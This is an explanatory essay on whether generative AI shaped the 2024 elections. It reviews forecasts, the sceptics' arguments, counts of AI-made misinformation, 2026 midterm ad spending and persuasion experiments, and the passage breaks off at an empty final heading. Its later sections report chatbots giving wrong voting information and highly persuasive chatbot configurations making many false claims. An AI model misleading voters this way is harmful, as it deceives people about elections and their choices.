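# Was 2024 "the AI election"? The evidence, and how to judge such claims

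## The forecasts for 2024 and the researchers who doubted them

In 2024 close to half the world's population had the chance to vote in an election. It was the first large round of national votes since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and made generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) available to the general public. Many politicians, technologists and journalists expected generative AI to harm the elections, and "the AI election" became a common name for the year. A few researchers who study communication and persuasion said, both before and after the votes, that these fears were exaggerated.

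Most of the warnings concerned misinformation, which here means false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant it to deceive. Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made audio, images or video of a person doing or saying something they did not, drew the most attention. In January 2024, for example, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting (Calvet-Bademunt, *The AI Election Panic*, 2025). Cheap fakes are misleading content made without AI, such as a real photograph with a false caption or a video slowed down to make a politician sound drunk.

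### What the forecasters expected

The phrase "the AI election" was in print by 27 June 2023, when Axios published *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election*. The article reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, expected a campaign "full, full of false information that anyone can generate" and thought every side and every politician would use generative AI to harm their opponents. The same month, he told CNBC that the elections would be a mess "because social media is not protecting us from false generated AI", as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*.

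In October 2023 Nancy Gibbs, director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, opened a panel by saying that history would look back on 2024 as the first AI election. In Harvard Magazine's account, *AI and Democracy*, she did not specify what would make it one, but the panel raised several possibilities. One was that deepfakes of politicians might spread instantly. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, said campaigns could in theory fit false messages to each voter, an extreme form of microtargeting (using data about small groups or individuals to send them different messages). Sharad Goel, a professor of public policy, worried that people might "just give up" and distrust every source.

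Few forecasters gave a number, but at a conference in December 2023 the investor Vinod Khosla put the chance that generative AI would be influential in the US election at 95%. *An army of 100 million bots and deepfakes* (Oreskovic, 2023) also reports that he would be surprised not to see at least 100 million persuasive bots engaging voters one-on-one.

Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change the course of voters' preferences (quoted in Calvet-Bademunt). At a forum in April 2024, she said that elections should be a competition of real people, "not of the robots, not of the AI technologies", according to Brussels Signal (2024). Digital Watch's *EU concerned about deepfakes in elections* reports a more guarded warning from her, that deepfakes take only half an hour to make and could undermine fair elections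 if people used them extensively.

Two surveys seemed to show that experts shared the alarm, though neither asked about AI in the elections of 2024. The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2024 drew on a survey of 1,490 experts from academia, business, government and civil society, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Misinformation and disinformation (falsehood meant to deceive) ranked first among risks over the next two years. The World Economic Forum (2024) attributed the growing concern largely to AI's potential, in the wrong hands, to flood information systems with false narratives. But the experts were rating how severe each risk would be, not whether it would happen. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", a separate item, ranked only 29th over two years and sixth over ten, according to the Forum's own summary.

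The other survey is the source of the often-repeated claim that 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and put this question to a subset, of whom 1,345 answered. The 86% combines those who chose "substantial" and "extreme" concern, and the question covered the next thirty years. Respondents could choose "extreme" because they thought the harm was likely, or because they thought it was unlikely but terrible. Grace, Stewart and colleagues also warn that expertise in AI research does not make someone an expert in forecasting.

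The tone softened as the year went on. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted that by May major outlets were running headlines such as "A.I. Promised to Upend the 2024 Campaign. It Hasn't Yet." Days before the US vote, Chow (2024) called the effects modest in *AI's Underwhelming Impact On the 2024 Elections*. The phrase "AI election" was still in use two years later. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), about the US midterms, carried the headline "Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you."

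### Use, reach and results

Whether 2024 was "the AI election" depends on whether the phrase means that campaigns and others widely used AI, that AI-made content reached many voters, or that AI changed results.

A claim about use is the easiest to support. A campaign that drafts its fundraising emails with a chatbot is evidence for it, even if no voter notices. A claim about reach requires measuring both prevalence and exposure. Prevalence is the share of a defined body of content that is AI-made, and exposure is how many people saw or heard a given piece of it. High prevalence doesn't imply high exposure, since thousands of AI-made posts may go unread while many people see a single clip.

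A claim about results also requires evidence of a persuasion effect, which is the change in attitude or vote that a message causes, measured against people who did not receive it. It also needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI. Suppose a party spreads a deepfake of its opponent but, without AI, would have spread a cruder fake with the same accusation. AI's contribution is the difference between the two fakes' effects, which may be small even if the accusation did real damage.

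The forecasts are unevenly split among claims about use, reach and results. Schmidt's remark about every politician concerned use, while his forecast of a campaign full of false information concerned reach, as did the World Economic Forum's forecast of a flood of false narratives. Khosla's forecast of 100 million bots concerned both use and reach, and someone could in principle count the bots. But his 95% figure depended on the word "influential", which he didn't define, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. Jourová's atomic bomb remark was about votes, and so potentially about results. Gibbs's remark is compatible with all three kinds of claim.

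For this reason, much of the later disagreement about 2024 is less real than it looks. *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024) describes an analysis by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They held that AI had mattered in that year's elections as a tool of mass communication, but that deepfakes had not, as far as they knew, decided any election. One person can call 2024 an AI election because of AI's role in communication, and another can reject the label because deepfakes decided no known election, without disagreeing about what happened.

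Some of the fears were about trust, which none of the three claims covers. Schmidt said that "you can't trust anything that you see or hear", and Goel said that people might give up. But a voter can lose confidence in every video she sees and still vote as she would have done. A related worry is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. A person can gain this advantage even if nobody has made a deepfake, as long as the public knows deepfakes exist.

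### The sceptics

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, writing with various co-authors, made the fullest case against the forecasts. In 2023 Simon was a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and Altay was an experimental psychologist at the University of Zurich. That year they and Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, published *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They considered the fears that AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation, judged all three speculative, and expected modest effects at best.

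A second text, *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (Simon, McBride and Altay, 2024), appeared in MIT Technology Review on 3 September 2024, two months before the US presidential election. By then Simon had become a research fellow at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, and the new co-author, Keegan McBride, worked on AI and government at the Oxford Internet Institute. They wrote that the early alarm appeared to have been "blown out of proportion" and, in a passage reproduced by the think tank CNAS, that the trend so far was unlikely to change in the elections still to come.

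In July 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the long version, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), which reviewed the evidence from 2024 and expanded the argument. The Reuters Institute published an excerpt, *Generative AI and elections*, for a wider audience.

Simon and Altay contributed to all four texts, so the four amount to one argument, updated as evidence came in, rather than four independent findings. The first was itself a forecast, made before the 2024 votes, and deserves some credit for that. Simon and Altay do not always represent the opposing side exactly. They open the 2025 paper by citing both surveys above as signs of worry about AI, without mentioning the 29th place or the thirty-year horizon.

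They sort the fears about AI and elections into six categories. Besides quantity and quality, these are personalised messages at scale, voters' growing reliance on chatbots for information, general uncertainty about what is real (including the liar's dividend), and close relationships between people and AI systems.

### More misinformation

The fear about quantity is that if false content costs almost nothing to make, there will be more of it, and it will crowd out the truth or sway voters.

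Simon, Altay and Mercier replied that a larger supply of misinformation raises consumption only if supply was short before or some demand was unmet, and they found no evidence of either. False stories were already abundant, cheap to produce and free to read, and most went unnoticed. The average internet user consumed very little misinformation, while a small and very active group consumed a great deal. People in this group looked for it because of traits such as low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not because they had better access to it. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online in every country, yet they are more popular where corruption is worse.

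In the 2025 version, Simon and Altay break the fear into three premises. The first is that AI will increase false content more than reliable content, which they grant for the sake of argument. The second is that the false content will reach people. They regard this as the main obstacle, because attention is limited and voters in a campaign already face more messages than they can take in. The third is that the content will persuade the people it reaches, which is a question for the evidence on votes. They also address the suggestion that a flood of AI content could degrade public debate without persuading anyone. They answer that most people rely on a handful of trusted sources, which would risk their reputations by using AI to mislead.

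This is a good argument about the average voter on a topic that many outlets cover. It is much weaker in what researchers call data voids, where little information circulates. Simon and Altay concede that AI-made content could have a stronger impact there, but add that it is unclear why it would outperform authentic content. Yet authentic content is scarce in a data void, so there may be little to outperform. Elections often create data voids, for example when a rumour spreads about a polling station on the morning of the vote, or when no newspaper covers a county race.

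Limited attention does not settle the matter either, because it caps how much people see in total but not the share of it that is AI-made. Demand also explains what people look for better than it explains what they see in advertising, which campaigns pay to show to people who never asked for it. In their 2023 essay, Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media and that they could not rule out larger harms elsewhere.

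### More convincing misinformation

Simon and Altay use "quality" to mean realism, as in text, pictures, sound and video that observers cannot reliably tell from the conventional kind. They accept that AI can produce such content, and even that it helps producers of misinformation more than it helps publishers, since a newsroom has a reputation to lose and a propagandist may not. Simon, Altay and Mercier had a different emphasis in 2023. They argued that reliable content was so much more common than misinformation that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to change the balance between the two, and they knew of no reason to expect such a large difference.

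In their 2025 paper, Simon and Altay argue that realism is not what makes a falsehood succeed. Photoshop has long let people fabricate convincing images, yet producers of misinformation keep choosing old photographs with new captions, or plain false statements. Simon and Altay argue that such material is good enough for an audience that wants support for a story it already favours and does not examine images closely. Realism can even make a falsehood less effective, since a very polished video may look staged and a plausible message may be dull.

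They add that the source matters more than realism. A poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary social media account, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the ordinary account's video, but it can do little to make the account more trustworthy.

Simon and Altay themselves raise the most serious objection to the point about cheap fakes, in a footnote. They argue that people preferred crude methods in the past because the alternatives took more effort. Once a convincing deepfake takes minutes instead of days, many propagandists may see little reason to settle for less. They therefore expect AI-made content to replace some of the crude kind, but leave it as an open empirical question whether the replacements would persuade more people, or fewer because they look too perfect. This makes the popularity of cheap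 fakes up to 2024 weak evidence about later elections. The Reuters Institute excerpt omits the footnote, so its readers would not know of this objection.

Political advertising has since moved quickly towards AI. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertisements in the United States, had identified 220 AI-made ones worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle, according to People's Daily's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thought its new figure was almost certainly too low. The increase shows how fast campaigns adopt a tool once it is cheap and good, but not that AI-made fakes are replacing crude ones, since an AI-made advertisement need not be deceptive. Nor does it measure the effect on voters, which Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026)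 described in late October as "yet to be seen".

The claim about sources is weak for a different reason, since AI can help someone borrow a source's credibility. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. A small outlet does not have the BBC's standing, and publication alone does not show how many people read or believed the stories. But the operatives did get false stories published under a trusted name, which AI supposedly could not supply.

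The BBC example treats realism and source as separate, but they are very nearly the same thing in the New Hampshire calls, which used a cloned voice. For someone who picks up the phone, a familiar voice is the main evidence of who is speaking, so a better imitation makes the apparent source more trustworthy.

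## Counting AI-made content and the people it reached

The New Hampshire calls show that AI-made content reached some voters in 2024, but one case cannot show how common such content was. To measure that, a researcher decides what counts as AI-made, chooses a body of content, finds the AI-made items in it and divides their number by the total. Choices made in the first three steps can change the result severalfold.

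### What goes into a share

AI often makes only part of a piece of content. A campaign video may combine a chatbot's script, an AI-generated voice and ordinary footage. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) covers ads "generated or enhanced through the use of AI". It would include this video if the project's coders noticed the voice. A count of deepfakes would include it only if the voice imitated a real person.

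AI-made content is not necessarily deceptive. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) distinguishes obvious from hidden uses of AI, and finds that influencers and political consultants often keep the AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because this lowers their legal and reputational risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general who is now Indonesia's president. The avatars belong in a count of AI-made campaign material, but fact-checkers would have little reason to debunk them.

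Researchers must also choose what unit to count. PolitiFact reported that in 2026 the group Citizens for Sanity posted six ads over several days with AI-made content mocking James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. Researchers could count these as six items or one incident.

Researchers would ideally study everything voters saw, but nobody has a record of that. They work instead with filtered collections, such as messages that went viral or claims that fact-checkers chose to examine.

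Detection depends on disclaimers, news reports, confessions and visible flaws, so counts are more likely to include conspicuous uses. Simon and Altay point out that AI's role in producing reliable information may be subtler, and so harder to detect, than its role in producing falsehoods. Counts can also be too high. Kapoor and Narayanan found that a database of AI incidents wrongly included a video featuring a hired stage actor.

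### The counts for 2024

Researchers and organisations published figures on AI-made content around the elections of 2024. In India, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard studied viral WhatsApp messages. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts reviewed its own checks, and Meta reviewed the misinformation that fact-checkers had identified on its platforms. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, collected misinformation about the US election, and there is a similar figure for Bangladesh. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted viral cases in the British, French and European Union elections.

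| Count | Body of content | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | fewer than two dozen (under 1.3%) |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms | under 1% |
| Bangladesh | Misinformation | 1.9% |
| News Literacy Project | Misinformation about the US election | about 6% |
| Alan Turing Institute | UK general election | 16 viral cases |
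| Alan Turing Institute | EU and French elections | 11 viral cases |

These percentages can represent few items. The Logically Facts figure, 1.35% of 1,695 checks, is about 23. If the fact-checkers had failed to recognise another 23 items as AI-made, the share would double to 2.7%. For AI to account for half of the checks, they would have had to miss more than 800. Poor detection could therefore have made the figure several times too low, and AI would still not be the main source of the falsehoods they examined.

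The Turing Institute's figures don't measure prevalence, because they have no denominator. Sixteen viral cases would be 32% of 50 viral falsehoods but 0.32% of 5,000.

The WhatsApp figure has a different denominator from the rest. Garimella and Chauchard looked at viral messages, both true and false, while the fact-checkers looked at claims that already seemed doubtful. Suppose one viral message in ten was misinformation, and all the AI-made messages were among them. AI would then account for about 1.2% of viral messages and about 12% of viral misinformation. The true figures may be very different, but the example shows why averaging the rows of the table makes no sense.

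Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheap fakes outnumbered AI-made fakes by seven to one in the News Literacy Project's collection, about ten to one at an Indian fact-checker and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh. If AI-made fakes were 6% of the News Literacy Project's collection, then cheap fakes were about 42%, and roughly half of the collection was neither.

### What the shares leave out

All the table's figures for AI's share of misinformation depend on what fact-checkers chose to check, which could bias them in either direction. A startling deepfake of a president attracts fact-checkers, which would push AI's share up. They may never notice a dull AI-written post about a county official, which would push it down. Private messages are a particular problem because fact-checkers usually learn of one only if a recipient passes it on. The Indian study is valuable partly because it examined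 WhatsApp messages, but it covered only those that had gone viral there.

The shares also count every item equally, however many people saw it. Suppose each of the 23 AI-made items in the Logically Facts collection had a million views and each of the other 1,672 had 10,000. AI-made items would then be 1.35% of the checks but 58% of the views. If the view counts were reversed, AI's share of the views would be close to zero. These figures can't be used to measure exposure without the number of views for each item.

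The most widely seen falsehoods may not have been mainly AI-made. Two of the biggest in the last weeks of the US campaign were the invented story about immigrants eating pets and the false claims about federal aid after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either. This is one expert's judgement about two stories in one country, so it is much weaker evidence than a count of views would be.

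The New Hampshire robocall is a rare case where we know the approximate reach. The magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact, and up to 20,000 voters received the call. A database of misinformation would count it as one item, the same as a post that a few dozen people saw.

Yet the call's effect is still unknown. It could have directly influenced at most 20,000 people, and some of them would have missed it or hung up. Kapoor and Narayanan add that it could work only on people who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. No one knows how many people believed this, or how many of them stayed home as a result.

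### The 78 cases

Another approach is to collect known uses of AI and examine each one. The magazine WIRED kept a database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024, and Kapoor and Narayanan analysed all 78 entries. For each, they asked whether someone intended to deceive and, if so, how much similar content would have cost to make without AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. The largest group of these was campaign material. In 19 of 22 campaign cases, the apparent aim was to improve the material. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out his typed messages at meetings with voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI-made presenters to avoid retaliation from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan also counted chatbots' wrong answers as non-deceptive, because a chatbot that gets a polling date wrong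 isn't trying to deceive, though such an answer can still mislead a voter.

Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Without them, 39 of 74 cases (53%) were not deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most AI use was not deceptive, and later published a correction.

They estimated that hiring a video editor, a voice actor or someone skilled in Photoshop would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars for any of the 39 deceptive cases. For instance, they suggest that an impersonator could have recorded the Biden message, since every recipient heard the same recording. Such fakes are therefore poor evidence that AI made the difference.

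This argument is persuasive for single fakes made by people with some money, which make up most of the database. It is less persuasive for large numbers of different fakes. A thousand recordings would cost $300,000 at $300 each, but only $1,000 at the magician's price of $1. The estimates also leave out time and the need to find a willing accomplice, since an actor may refuse the job or talk to the police.

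The half-and-half split also can't be taken to represent AI use in general, because the database contains only cases that somebody noticed and thought worth recording, and successful hidden fakes are hard to notice. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the low total could mean either few deepfakes or many gaps in the database. They mention that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023.

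### Counting elections instead of items

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a global body of scientists, found incidents involving generative AI in about 80% of the 2024 elections it examined. It recorded 215 incidents in all.

The panel's 80% is compatible with AI making up 1% of misinformation, because it includes every election with at least one incident. A country with a single AI-made clip counts as much as a country with dozens. Suppose 1% of the misinformation in every election is AI-made, and someone examines 160 items from each. The chance that none of the 160 is AI-made is 0.99 to the power of 160, or about 20%, so AI would turn up in about 80% of elections.

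The panel's figure shows that people tried generative AI in most of the elections examined, but it is poor evidence of how many people the content reached. The more thoroughly researchers search, the closer the share of elections with at least one incident will come to 100%, even if AI-made content stays rare in all of them.

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Advertising in the US midterms of November 2026 is easier to measure than misinformation, because there are estimates of spending on both AI-made ads and all ads. The Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 AI-made ads when it published its first count in May, and its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at $19.7 million or more. By early September the project had found 164 ads worth almost $80 million, and by mid-October the 220 ads worth $137 million mentioned in the previous section. After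 the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited the journalism institute Poynter for the $187 million total.

These sums are a small share of total spending, which passed $7 billion for the cycle in late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $137 million is about 2% of $7 billion. The $187 million is 2.7%, which is slightly too high because campaigns kept buying ordinary ads after the $7 billion estimate. The tracking firm AdImpact had projected $11.6 billion for the whole cycle, as TV Technology's *Study: 2026 Election Cycle to Hit Record $11.6 Billion Ad Spend* reported, and the $187 million is 1.6% of that.

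In May, known AI-made ads made up about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and governors' races. By mid-October, spending on these ads had grown sevenfold, but their share of all spending had only about doubled. This suggests that much of the growth came from the overall rise in ad spending during the campaign season, though the comparison is rough because the two totals may not cover the same races.

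All of these shares are minimums. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI-made ads through disclaimers, reports by the news media and AdImpact, and its own staff, who flag suspicious images for the team to confirm. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that no federal rule requires a disclaimer and that only 30 states have their own rules. Only 27% of the 220 ads carried a disclaimer.

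The share could be far higher than 2% or 3% if ads with AI-drafted scripts counted as AI-made. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Some of them use it to draft scripts, and that use isn't visible in the finished ad.

Spending on AI-made ads has certainly risen very sharply since 2024, but the headline figure for the increase is unreliable. Deck writes that spending was more than 3,000 times higher than in the previous cycle, for which the Wesleyan project had identified less than $50,000. That is less than 0.004% of the $1.35 billion that, according to Simon and Altay, was spent on online ads at Google and Meta alone during the 2024 presidential election. With such a small baseline, even a small omission changes the ratio greatly.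 If the project missed a single $1 million ad in 2024, the increase would be less than 180-fold. The project could have missed ads that year, because it described its tracking of AI-made ads as new in May 2026 and may have searched less thoroughly before.

Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democrats for 12%, according to Greenwood. One party therefore had a much higher share than the national 2% or 3%, and particular races probably did too.

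Ad spending is a rough guide to how many people saw the content. Advertisers pay more to reach more people, but prices vary between markets, and unpaid posts can spread too.

### Chatbots as a source of election information

Some voters came across AI-made content because they asked for it. Simon and Altay cite a survey which found that 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics in 2024. Before the 2026 midterms, the Pew Research Center found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information related to the election, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). But an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), put the figure at 21%.

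The wording explains much of the gap. Pew's figure covers people who had used a chatbot, while AP-NORC's also includes people who planned to use AI, some of whom presumably never did. "AI" is also broader than "chatbot", so someone who reads the AI-written summary above search results might say yes to AP-NORC and no to Pew. Pew's figure, published on 23 October, also missed anyone who first asked a chatbot in the last days before the vote. Sampling error is unlikely to account for a gap of 13 percentage points, since the margin in a typical national poll is three or four.

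Jonathan Nagler, who co-directs a centre on social media, AI and politics at New York University, found that between 5% and 18% of the queries in his collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations were political. These are shares of queries, not of people, so a few users could have asked many of the political questions. Users asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for advice on whom to vote for.

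Two audits tested whether chatbots get such facts right. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, asked them when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Bode and Groome report that accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95%, but lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The other audit, for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of their answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated.

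So one audit implies an error rate of 5 to 8% and the other 14%. The choice of chatbots may account for most of the difference. In the second audit, the error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%, which is within Greene's range. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web.

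The scoring can matter as much as the sample. An auditor who counts outdated answers as errors will find more errors than one who counts only answers that were never true. Some models in Greene's audit refused to answer, and an auditor can count refusals in the denominator or leave them out. If a chatbot refuses 20 questions out of 100 and gets six wrong, its error rate is 6% of all the questions but 7.5% of the 80 it answered.

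People also don't use the seven chatbots equally, so the average error rate across them is not the rate voters encountered. If most voters used ChatGPT, the typical rate in the second audit would be nearer 10% than 14%. If each of Pew's 8% asked one question about how to vote, and between 5% and 14% of the answers were wrong, then between 0.4% and 1.1% of US adults, or roughly one to three million people, would have received a wrong answer. Fewer would have acted on one, since some would have checked the answer elsewhere or noticed the mistake.

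## Estimating whether AI changed votes

To judge whether AI-made content changed an election result, a researcher needs to know how many people saw it, what share of them voted differently because of it, and the size of the winning margin. Even a perfect count of the people who saw it isn't enough without the other two figures.

Suppose 200,000 voters hear a fake clip of a candidate who goes on to lose by 50,000 votes. If the clip made 1% of them switch to her opponent, she lost 2,000 votes and he gained 2,000, so the margin moved by 4,000 and she would have lost without the clip too. To change the result, the clip had to make about 25,000 people switch, or 12.5% of everyone who heard it. If it led her supporters to stay at home instead, about 50,000 of them had to do so, because each one moves the margin by only one vote.

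These percentages understate the difficulty, because only people who would have voted for her can switch away from her. If half the listeners already supported her opponent, the clip had to convert a quarter of the rest. If a cruder fake would have converted 0.8% of listeners instead of 1%, AI added only 400 switchers, which moved the margin by 800 votes.

The same clip could decide a closer race. If she had lost by 3,000 votes, a 1% effect would have been more than enough to change the result.

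### What campaigns achieve without AI

The share of people who change their vote is hard to measure because ballots are secret and because people who come across a message often differ from people who don't. Field experiments address the second problem by randomly choosing who receives the message. Simon and Altay base much of their case on such experiments.

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which greatly enlarged the evidence on personal contact and also showed an average effect of zero. Some campaigns persuaded voters by contacting them long before election day, but the effect faded before the vote.

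Experiments can't easily tell a zero effect from a very small one. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites the same work for a looser estimate, that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Even a very small effect could matter in the example above, because an advertisement that reached all 5 million voters and switched 0.5% of them would produce the 25,000 switchers.

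Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested a much longer campaign, an eight-month programme of social media ads against Donald Trump in 2020. The trial covered about 2 million voters whom the campaign considered persuadable, and more than 1.7 million of them received an average of 754 ads each. Overall turnout did not change. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the fall could easily be chance. Simon and Altay cite the trial as evidence that ads barely affect voters. But the trial measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for, so it doesn't show how many changed sides.

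In another experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how favourably people viewed the candidates.

All this evidence applies to AI only if AI-made material persuades about as well as ordinary material. Research at Utah Valley University suggests that it does, finding that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. That is somewhat reassuring if a deepfake replaces a real video with the same content, but less so if it shows a candidate confessing to a crime she did not commit, because no real video of that exists.

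### Microtargeting

AI might also make messages more persuasive by tailoring each one to its reader. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) tested this with political messages written by GPT-4. The messages persuaded people, but tailored ones had no statistically detectable advantage over generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two American studies of controversial issues.

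A far larger set of experiments did detect a small advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots information about the people they were talking to, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. This added an average of 0.43 points to the change in opinion on a 0–100 scale, and none of the personalization methods they tried added more than one point. Smaller studies could easily miss an effect of that size.

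*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is less sceptical, stating that microtargeting has worked in a variety of settings and that most scholars accept its persuasive power. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure persuasion. Simon and Altay point out that effects are much larger when researchers ask people how persuasive a message seems than when they measure people's opinions after reading it. People tend to give high ratings to messages they already agree with.

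With AI, a campaign can now write a thousand versions of a microtargeted ad for almost nothing, but it still needs reliable data to match each version to a voter, and it still has to pay a platform to show it.

### Chatbots that argue back

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from experiments in which people discussed politics with a chatbot. Participants read the chatbot's arguments and replied to them, whereas many people in the treatment group of an advertising field experiment barely notice the ads.

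For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues recruited more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect was larger among people who initially favored the other candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Bailey and Torres (2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the overall shift was "not a huge effect".

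Policy opinions moved much further. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

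*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human experts, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The chatbots out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Their advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the chatbots to human message length and speed. This suggests that AI persuades better mainly because it can fit more claims into a conversation.

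| Experiments | Participants | Average immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US election | more than 2,300 | 2–3 points | about a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36–42% after one month (one model) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

The 12.9 points in the last row come from the conversations the researchers could later follow up. Judging by the three rows, a conversation in the last week of a campaign could still have most of its effect on election day, whereas most of the effect of one in the spring would be gone by November.

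The points in the table measure average movement along a scale, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in ten moved by 100. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 on a scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote against her. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But some people change their answer when asked twice, even if nothing happens in between, and a policy opinion is easier to change than a vote for president.

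Lin and colleagues found the same contrast. In their test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects were above 10 points, several times larger than in the presidential race. Most Americans had known for years what they thought of Trump, but few had strong opinions about the ballot measure. The danger from persuasive chatbots is therefore probably greatest in referendums and little-known local races.

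In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the chatbots' factual claims were accurate, but the most persuasive configurations made many more claims and got about 30% of them wrong. The errors don't seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. But participants in the 2026 experiments mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

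### Would voters listen outside an experiment?

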